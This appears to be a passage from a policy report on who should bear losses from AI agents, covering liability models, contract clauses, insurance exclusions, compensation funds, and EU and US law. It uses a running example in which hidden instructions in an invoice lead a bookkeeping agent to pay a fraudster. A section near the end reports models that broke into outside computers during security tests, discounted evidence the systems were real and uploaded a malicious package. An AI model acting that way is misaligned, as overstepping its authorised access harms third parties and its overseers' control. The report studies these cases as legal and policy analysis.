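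### The case for making users liable

Users understand the task best and often have the last chance to stop a mistake. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, examine this argument with a mathematical model. A professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, asks an AI system whether to go ahead with something that might harm other people. The system is sometimes unreliable, and its answer is then right only half the time. Otherwise its answer is right. The professional can pay to check the answer, but a check catches only some unreliable answers. The developer can spend money to make the system reliable more often, but buyers cannot see how much it has spent.

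If the professional is liable, they check whenever it is worth the cost and go ahead only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. But the developer makes no effort to improve reliability, because it owes nothing for mistakes and cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but the professional usually has less reason to check. (A professional who fears for their reputation may instead become too cautious and refuse to use the system, knowing that they will not bother to check it.)

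User liability can therefore give the better overall result only if it leads users to check. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with invented values, such as a check that catches 80% of unreliable answers. With those values, a liable professional checks if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. User liability is better from about 14% to about 65% reliability, at which point about 83% of the system's answers are right. Above that point, the developer's investment is worth more than the user's checks. The exact percentages don't apply to real products, but the pattern does. The case for moving liability from users to developers becomes stronger as AI systems improve.

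The case for user liability is weaker still when users approve requests without reading them. If people approve nearly every request out of habit, making them liable may give injured parties someone easy to sue but lead to very little checking. However, Anthropic's reported approval rate comes from users of a programming tool, most of whom were probably not thinking about liability for harm to a third party. An accounting firm that could lose $1 million might read requests more carefully.

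The model's most important assumption is that buyers cannot tell how reliable a system is. If they can, De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is ideal, because users will pay more for a reliable system and the developer will invest in reliability to charge that higher price. Jacob and Lovat reach a similar result for a monopoly supplier of industrial technology. Its customers can see how safe the technology is, so it can charge them for the full benefit of any improvement and has enough incentive to invest without liability. Competition lowers the price and weakens that incentive, so some supplier liability may then be useful.

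Public, comparable safety tests would therefore strengthen the case for making users liable rather than developers, while secrecy weakens it. Neither model includes a separate deployer between the developer and the user. A deployer may understand the developer's test results much better than an accounting firm would, which is a reason to make the deployer liable for choosing an unsafe AI model.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the user checked the answer. This gives users a strong reason to check, but they may do so only to transfer the liability, even when the check is a waste of money. If the system becomes so reliable that users stop checking, the developer is no longer liable and has no reason to improve it. The rule also requires proof that the user checked, and a click on "approve" would not prove that the accounting firm had read the request.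 Sharing the liability has the same drawback as in our first example, because a larger share for the user makes the user check more but leaves the developer with less reason to invest.

### Side effects and evidence

Improving one safeguard can weaken another. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, when users become better at catching mistakes, the developer may spend less on preventing them because it expects to pay for fewer. A more reliable system can also lead users to stop checking while checks are still worthwhile. The combined benefit of better approval screens and better-trained models may therefore be smaller than the sum of their separate benefits.

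Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. In the payment-agent case, the developer's own tests prove that it knew about the flaw. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose new risks, and argues that no change to liability rules can fully solve this. He proposes regulation that gives government bodies or independent experts the power to make sure that developers investigate. Courts could reduce the problem by treating a failure to test as carelessness, but they would have to know which tests a careful developer would have run.

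A company that faces more liability may also release its products later. If a product is useful, the delay makes people wait longer for its benefits, but it may be worthwhile if the company uses the time to add a payee check.

These predictions about AI companies come from theory, and none of the works discussed here measures how much an AI developer or deployer changed its safety spending after a change in liability. The evidence about real companies comes from other industries and mostly concerns withdrawal from risky business. Jacob and Lovat describe how, in the United States in the 1980s, strict liability and joint and several liability led to unexpectedly large debts for environmental damage. Insurers excluded such damage from their policies, and banks became more reluctant to lend to hazardous industries such as chemicals. Suppliers of raw materials for medical implants also withdrew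 because of lawsuits. Neither episode shows whether the companies that stayed became more careful.

The evidence on juries is more direct but comes from an experiment. Nguyen and colleagues told some of their mock jurors about rules under which a small change in a party's share of fault could greatly change what it paid. These jurors rarely responded by moving their percentages across the threshold where the payment changed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care could protect victims' compensation, with little risk that jurors would change their findings to avoid it.

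Developers are more likely to withdraw open-weight models than models they sell access to, because they cannot raise the price of a free model to cover their expected liability. Suppose 1,000 deployers use a free model in payment agents, everyone takes every precaution, and 20 clients a year still lose $1 million each. A strictly liable developer responsible for 50% of the losses would owe $10 million a year, and would probably stop releasing new versions or start charging for them. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for those losses, so it could continue to offer the model for free. If it withdrew the model, deployers could keep running the copies they already had, but the developer would no longer correct them.

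## Contracts, insurance and compensation funds

Liability gives a company a reason to take care only if the company ends up bearing the loss. A company may avoid the loss by agreeing in advance that another company will cover it, or by paying an insurer to do so. Even if a court held the developer liable for half of the client's $1 million loss, the developer might pay none of it.

### What developers' terms provide

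A supplier can refuse to promise that its product works (a warranty disclaimer), limit what it will pay for losses (a liability cap), or have its customer promise to cover claims that outsiders bring against it (an indemnity). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include all three. The company provides its services "as is". The terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, even for negligence or strict product liability, and neither side owes the other anything for indirect losses such as lost profits. Customers must judge whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it.

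The indemnities are exempt from the cap. Anthropic covers claims that paid use of its models infringes someone's intellectual property. The customer covers claims related to the data that it or its users submit, and to uses that break Anthropic's policies. If the developer in the payment-agent case used these terms, its indemnity would not cover a stolen payment. The deployer's might, since the fraudulent invoice was data that the user submitted. But the deployer could reply that the client's complaint is about the model and not the invoice, and courts often require clear wording before they apply an indemnity to the indemnified company's own negligence.

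The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement is broader, making the customer cover claims related to "Customer Applications", which would include a bookkeeping agent. OpenAI caps its liability at 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The version dated January 2026 keeps that limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks the agreement. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap its liability at $1,000 for merchants that send it product listings.

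If the accounting firm had used an agent that OpenAI runs itself, there would be no separate deployer to share the cost. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state, for users of its agents: "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." They also require users to supervise the agent as closely as the task calls for.

To see how such clauses change who pays the $1 million, suppose again that a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the user. The deployer has 50 customers like the accounting firm and pays the developer $60,000 a year in fees.

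| Situation | Developer bears | Deployer bears | User bears | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract terms | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Client collects everything from the deployer, and the developer's liability to the deployer is capped | $60,000 | $740,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Deployer indemnifies developer | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| User also indemnifies deployer | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
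| Several liability, deployer has only $200,000, no indemnity | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, but deployer indemnifies developer | $375,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $225,000 |

The cap protects the developer if the client sues the deployer, and the indemnity protects it if the client sues the developer directly. Both shift the cost to the deployer. Because the cap depends on the deployer's size rather than the size of the loss, small deployers can recover the least.

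The last row shows that an indemnity can hurt a victim who never signed it. The deployer owes the client $300,000 and now also owes the developer $500,000. If the two creditors divide the deployer's $200,000 in proportion to their claims, the client receives $75,000 from the deployer instead of the full $200,000.

An indemnity, like an E-liability ledger, passes a burden from seller to buyer. But the ledger records a measured quantity, so a builder can see how many tonnes of emissions come with the steel and look for a cleaner supplier. A deployer that signs an indemnity accepts future losses of unknown size, and the developer doesn't have to disclose how often its model fails. The developer also bears any loss the deployer can't pay, such as the $375,000 in the last row, whereas a steelworks doesn't take back its emissions when a buyer goes bankrupt.

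### Bargaining around liability

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people can bargain without cost, they will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law makes liable. In the earlier example, the developer's $15,000 of training and the deployer's $12,000 payee check were both worthwhile. No fixed split of the loss made both companies act, but a contract could. If the law puts the whole loss on the deployer, the training would save it another $20,000 a year once it has the check, so both companies would gain if it paid the developer $17,000 to do the training. If the law puts the loss on the developer, the developer could pay the deployer to do the check. The law would then affect how much money each company has, but not which precautions they take.

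OpenAI's existing terms contain a precedent for such a bargain. OpenAI promises to cover intellectual property claims over its models' output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A developer could similarly promise to cover every loss from hidden instructions if the deployer had installed a payee check. The deployer would install the check to keep the cover, and the developer would do the training because it bore all the remaining losses. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI include no such promise.

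Bargaining may not fix this, partly because the client takes no part in it. The client probably doesn't know that the developer exists, so it cannot offer to pay for the training. If victims seldom prove their claims, the developer and the deployer can both save money by doing less, and they have no reason to write the client's interests into their contract. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a legal shield for developers that accept safety measures such as audits. They would be immune from claims by businesses and users that chose the product, but outsiders such as the client could still sue them.

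Small deployers can rarely change their contracts with developers. They accept standard terms with a click, and Anthropic can amend its terms on 30 days' notice. They also can't easily tell what they are buying. A deployer that can't check whether the developer did the training has little reason to pay $17,000 for it. Even a deployer that could check might wait for other customers to pay, because training the model once protects every customer.

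Bargaining also fails when a party cannot pay for the harm it causes. A deployer with $200,000 in assets would not spend $15,000 on training because it has so little to lose. These failures are a reason to make some rights impossible to sign away, and some current bills would void clauses that shift liability.

### Insurers withdraw

Insurance can enable a poor company to pay for losses. Suppose the developer has done its training and the deployer owes the client for every loss. An insurer that charged only its expected costs would charge a deployer $40,000 a year without a payee check and $20,000 with one, so an insured deployer would spend $12,000 on the check to save $20,000 in premiums. But a deployer with $200,000 in assets wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily, because without either the insurance or the check it stands to lose only $8,000 a year on average. Someone, such as a legislature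 or a large customer, would have to require the insurance.

In the United States, insurers have mostly moved the other way. A general liability policy covers a business against claims for bodily injury, property damage, and certain other harms such as defamation. Many policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), one removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising from generative AI, another removes only the cover for defamation and similar harms, and a third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI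 Exposures* reproduces the definition, which includes any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", and therefore every language model.

These exclusions would make little difference to the payment-agent case, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial losses. The accounting firm would turn to its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies and for policies that protect directors. It removes cover for any use or development of AI, and even for failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A firm with that exclusion would have to compensate the client from its own funds.

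It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that insurers were still deciding, and that some might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. "Admitted" insurers, which are licensed by a state, offered no replacement product. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

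The law firm Fenwick compares this to the history of cyber insurance, in which insurers first excluded hacking from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it. Insurers have begun to take the second step for AI, but slowly. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding wording that expressly covers AI. In the United States, Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies underwriters with evidence about AI risks, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies have not bought a policy specifically for AI (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

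Insurers that do sell AI cover want evidence about the system first. Armilla, a start-up that began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses an AI tool and covers losses if the tool later performs worse than expected. Such a policy might not pay in our example, where the model failed about as often as the developer had predicted from its tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, audits agents against its own safety standard. A small deployer cannot test a model itself or get a lower premium for a safer one, but audits of this kind could make both possible. Questions borrowed from cyber insurance are less useful, if Kenneally is right that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

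Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market has no clear standard and that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new AI exclusions too. Exclusions also make indemnities less valuable. If a deployer has promised to cover an $800,000 loss but its policy excludes AI, it can pay only from its own assets, and any shortfall falls on the developer or the client.

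### Funds that pay without dividing blame

A compensation fund can pay victims without deciding who was at fault. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, and a tax on each dose of vaccine pays for it. The programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain listed injuries unless the government shows otherwise. Hilbert notes that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury. The programme has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s, according to Haykel.

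The fund removes the link between a company's care and its costs, since the tax on a dose does not fall when the maker improves its safety record. Suppose ten developers each supply the model for 1,000 accounting firms, and all ten contribute equally to a fund for stolen payments. One of them stops its training, which saves it $15 million a year and causes 20 more losses of $1 million each. Its share of the extra $20 million is only $2 million, so it gains $13 million. Vaccine makers still need a regulator's approval to sell their products, which partly makes up for the weaker incentive, but a bookkeeping agent needs no comparable approval. The fund could charge each developer according to its record, but it would then have to work out whose model caused each loss.

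Haykel also warns that if membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave rather than subsidise the others. He adds that nobody yet has enough data on AI failures to set the contributions, partly because agents can go wrong in so many settings. He suggests starting with narrow trials, such as a fund for unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. The client in our case might qualify, although the fund would have to decide whether a payment that the user approved without reading counts as unauthorised.

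Nuclear law directs liability for an accident to one party, an approach called channelling. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if it was not at fault, and victims generally cannot sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability is usually capped. American law reaches a similar result by having the operator's insurance cover anyone who is liable. A pool funded by all reactor operators covers damage beyond that insurance. Victims know whom to claim against, and insurers don't have to cover every supplier separately for the same accident.

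In exchange, suppliers no longer fear being sued by victims, and an operator whose liability is capped doesn't face the full cost of a disaster. Safety therefore depends heavily on licensing, inspections and the operator's demands on its suppliers. A utility that buys a reactor can inspect the work and hire engineers who understand it. In the payment-agent case, the deployer is the closest match to the operator, but it can do neither with a language model. If the law channelled every claim to the deployer, the deployer would install the payee check, but the developer would have no reason to do the training unless the deployer could pay for it and verify it. Developers' indemnity clauses already channel costs towards deployers, but without the compulsory insurance that enables a nuclear operator to pay.

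The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund weakens deterrence less. Haykel describes how it compensates victims when those responsible cannot or will not pay, then tries to recover the money from them. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the client its $1 million within months and then pursue the developer, the deployer and the user. They would still have to argue about their shares, but the client would not have to wait. If one of them had gone bankrupt, the fund would bear that party's share, and whoever financed the fund would be paying for that party's carelessness.

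## What existing law says about developers, deployers and users

No compensation fund exists for AI losses, so the client in the payment-agent case needs a legal claim against somebody. EU and US law both give less protection to people who have lost money than to people who have been injured or had their property damaged.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the EU market, or into service there, after 8 December 2026. The old directive left unclear whether software was a product. The new one covers software whether it runs on the customer's device or on the maker's servers. According to the recitals, which explain the articles, providers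 of AI systems count as manufacturers.

In the payment-agent case, the deployer is the manufacturer of the bookkeeping agent. The developer's model counts as a component of the agent, because a component can be intangible. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, both the developer and the deployer are liable. The deployer is responsible for every component it built into the agent, including any it could not have repaired.

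The accounting firm only uses the agent, so it isn't a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT remains liable for mistakes in them, but under the ordinary rules rather than as a manufacturer. A firm becomes a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own brand, or if it substantially modifies the agent without the maker's consent and then supplies it or puts it into service. Fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification if it changed what the product does in a way the maker had not foreseen and made the product more dangerous.

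Many AI developers are based outside the EU, where European victims would find it hard to sue them. In those cases, the importer and the developer's authorised representative in the EU are also liable. If a victim asks a distributor who supplied the product, the distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month.

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for the software's faults, not the volunteers who wrote it. Giving software away is not enough to qualify for the exemption, because a business can supply a product commercially without charging for it. A developer that gave its model away escaped its whole share of the loss under the shared emissions scheme, but under the directive it would escape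 only if it was not acting commercially. The recitals generally exempt software on open repositories, but not if a company put it there as part of its business. It is unclear how courts will treat a company that releases an open-weight model to attract customers for its paid services.

### Who pays, and for which losses

Companies liable for the same damage under the directive are jointly and severally liable. A third party's part in the harm does not reduce their liability, and the recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. The fraudster's share of the blame would therefore not reduce the victim's compensation, although the victim's own carelessness can reduce it.

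A company that has paid the victim can try to recover money from the others, but the directive leaves national law to determine how much. The directive voids any contract term that limits liability to the victim and forbids national ceilings on that liability. But it expressly lets a small software maker agree with its customer that the customer will not reclaim damages paid to the victim. National law determines whether a large developer could enforce a liability cap against a deployer.

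The directive's biggest limit is on the kinds of loss it covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of data they do not use for work. Purely financial loss does not qualify, so the client would get nothing under the directive for the stolen $1 million. Likewise, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that any company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer.

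Suppose instead that the hidden text had told the agent to delete a private client's family photographs, which were stored with the tax papers, and that a specialist had charged $20,000 to recover them. The client could now claim the full $20,000 from either the developer or the deployer. If the deployer were bankrupt, the developer would owe all of it, and the accounting firm's careless approval would not reduce the sum. Under several liability, a developer with 50% of the fault would have owed $10,000.

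### Proving that an AI system was defective

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, even if it comes with a list of warnings. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, what other products it will work with, and whether it can keep learning after sale. Foreseeable use includes some careless use, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. If nearly all users approve requests by habit, a deployer will struggle to argue that it could not foresee a user approving one without reading it.

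A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order a company to present technical records in an understandable form. This only partly solves the problem that different firms hold different parts of the record. The rule covers evidence that the defendant has and leaves requests to third parties to national law, so a victim who sues only the deployer may never see the developer's test results.

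Courts must presume a defect in three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, for instance by lacking logs that the law requires.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

Courts presume that a defect caused the damage if the defect has been established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after evidence has been disclosed, the victim has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely for courts to presume it. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

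One of a manufacturer's defences is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available at the time. This would not help the developer in our case, even if it did not know how to fix the flaw, because it found the flaw in its own tests. The developer could instead argue that the model is not defective because the public does not expect a model to resist every hidden instruction.

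The developer could also use a defence for component makers, by proving that the defect lay in the design of the finished product, which had no payee check. If that argument succeeded, only the deployer would be liable. The argument has some force in version A, but the model's flaw was just as necessary for the loss, and a court might well find both the model and the agent defective.

A manufacturer that can still update its software after sale also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply security updates that the product needs to stay safe. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for as long as it offers the model, so it remains liable in this way throughout. A developer of open weights can more easily argue that a later defect was beyond its control.

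### National laws, ready and late

EU member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from a few months earlier, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed a new act, which Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill before parliament.

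Delay matters because a directive binds states rather than companies, so an Austrian victim generally could not sue a developer under the directive itself. Austrian courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

The national laws also differ. Finland will still not accept a manufacturer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed a test for presuming a defect that is easier to meet than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this.

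For the stolen $1 million, the client has to rely on national contract and negligence law. The EU has no separate liability regime for AI because the Commission withdrew its proposal for one in October 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). The result depends on the country. French law makes people liable for harm caused by their fault, including financial harm, so a French client could sue the developer and the deployer as well as the accounting firm. German law mostly does not cover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, so a German client would depend on its contract with the accounting firm.

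European payment law requires something close to the missing check. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name the payer gives with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer if they do not match. Businesses can opt out for payments they submit in bulk. Like the flag in version B, the warning prevents a loss only if somebody reads it.

### When a customer becomes a provider

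The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties, backed by fines, but does not itself entitle victims to compensation. A breach of one of these duties may still help a victim who sues, because it can lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

Under the EU AI Act, most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider has to manage risks, test the system, document it and make it keep logs. Article 25 transfers these duties to another company, even one that only uses the system, if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its safety assessment and it either affects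 compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.

If an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that particular system. All of the provider's duties pass to the employer; the two companies don't share them. Because the employer may not know how the chatbot was trained or tested, Article 25 requires the original provider to supply information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid the duty to help by putting this prohibition in its terms, and a customer that ignores it is left with duties it may be unable to perform.

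This part of the Act is not yet in force. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that authorities began enforcing other parts on 2 August 2026, but *KI-Verordnung* (Politikexpress, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some rules. The high-risk rules, including Article 25, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 25 would not affect the payment-agent case, because an agent that pays invoices is not on the high-risk list.

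### American negligence and product liability

The United States has no equivalent of the Product Liability Directive for AI. Victims mostly rely on state law, by proving negligence or a product defect. Product liability is strict in name, but in many states a victim who claims a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. This is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. American courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

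The rules for component suppliers matter most to model developers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the supplier is not liable for a defective product that someone else builds with its component. In California, a supplier that adequately warns a knowledgeable business customer can sometimes rely on that customer to warn everyone else.

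A developer that sells the same model to thousands of deployers takes little part in designing any one product, so the client would have to show that the model itself was defective. A rival model that followed hidden instructions a third as often at a similar cost would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. The claim would be much weaker if every model on the market failed at about the same rate.

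Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap, in which everyone is excused because the machine was unpredictable. But the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was more at fault, so the developer in our case could blame the deployer.

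### Three cases, three positions in the chain

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the deployer liable for a chatbot's error. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

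The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. It also did not consider whether a software supplier should pay part of the damages. The case is still useful for the payment-agent client, because Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss from a company he had dealt with directly, and the client has the same kind of relationship with the accounting firm.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows how a vendor can be liable to someone it never dealt with. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main discrimination claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025,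 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

Whether a vendor counts as an employer's agent under this reasoning depends on what the employer delegated. Software that in effect decides who is rejected might make its vendor an agent, but a spreadsheet used to sort applicants does not. As AI agents take over more decisions, the reasoning could cover more vendors. But the ruling interpreted discrimination statutes that expressly mention agents, and does not automatically extend to claims over lost money.

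The claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* extended to Google as an alleged technology supplier. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with chatbots on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that it had supplied technology and substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, which, if true, could make it liable as a component manufacturer.

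The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or how to divide the fault. Google was also in an unusual position because the app's founders had worked on Google's language models and later returned to the company. A developer that only sells access to a model is much less involved in its customers' products. The *Benavides* verdict against Tesla is therefore a better example of a jury assigning each party a percentage of fault, though it concerned a car and its driver.

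### Suing over the payment in California

If the payment-agent client sues in California, the accounting firm is the easiest target, because it agreed to handle the client's money and approved the payment. AB 316 also prevents the firm from arguing that the agent acted on its own.

The economic loss rule is an obstacle to the claims against the deployer and the developer. People generally cannot recover purely financial losses from a stranger who was merely careless, and strict product liability does not cover such losses either. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The leak had driven away their customers but had not damaged their property, so they could not recover that income in negligence.

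California courts make exceptions where a transaction was meant to affect the victim and was closely connected to the harm. The deployer sold a product that pays bills for clients, so the client could argue that the sale was meant to affect clients like this one. The developer sold a general-purpose model, so the client's argument against it is weaker. Wang and colleagues' point about the makers of telephones and other general tools also applies here.

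If the court did hold all three liable in negligence, each would owe the full $1 million, because California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses. If the economic loss rule protected the developer and the deployer, the accounting firm, as the user, would owe everything. It could then seek to recover the money under its contract with the deployer, but at $200 a month, a cap equal to 12 months' fees would limit its recovery to $2,400. The firm would bear the remaining $997,600, making it the liability sink that Porter and colleagues described.

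### When a developer's own model breaks in

In the summer of 2026, several developers' models entered outside companies' computers during security tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their models, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

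In each incident one company was largely developer, deployer and user at once, but it is still doubtful which law would make it pay.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue for some of their losses. The engineers intended their models to break into computers, but only practice targets that they were allowed to attack. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, and no settled rule lets a court use a model's apparent aims instead. AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't supply the intent that a hacking claim requires. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also expressly rules out claims for negligent software design. European Union law on attacks against information systems also requires intent.

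Intent is easier to show when a company knows that the owner of a system objects. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but the judge found that Amazon probably had not. An appeals court paused the order later that month. A developer that repeated a test after learning that its models had escaped would be in a somewhat different position from Perplexity, but it would find it harder to call the second intrusion an accident.

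Negligence fits the test incidents better. Disconnecting a test network from the internet is an ordinary precaution, and a developer that trains a model to break into computers can foresee what may happen without that precaution. But a company that spends $500,000 investigating an intrusion has suffered a financial loss, so it may face the same economic loss rule as the client. Its claim would be stronger if the model had physically damaged equipment, and perhaps if it had destroyed data.

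The Product Liability Directive would not help these companies, because only individuals can claim under it. Even a person whose private files had been destroyed might fail, because a developer has a defence if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. Testing an unreleased model in California may not count as either. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents have intensified the European debate over who should be responsible for harm, including harm that occurs during testing and before a product is on sale.

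## Current proposals for AI liability

If the payment-agent client sued in California today, it would probably recover its $1 million only from the accounting firm. A company whose computers an AI agent broke into might have no good claim against anyone. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed ways to fill these gaps, but they disagree about who should bear the losses. None of the federal proposals has become law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

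### Relying on existing law

The Trump administration would mostly leave it to the courts to decide who is liable for AI harms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI's creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

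At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm praised the flexibility of the common law, saying that courts can adapt old principles to new machines without waiting for Congress to foresee every accident. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Critics reply that existing law doesn't settle who pays. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell those models to do. Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that possibly nobody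 would be liable.

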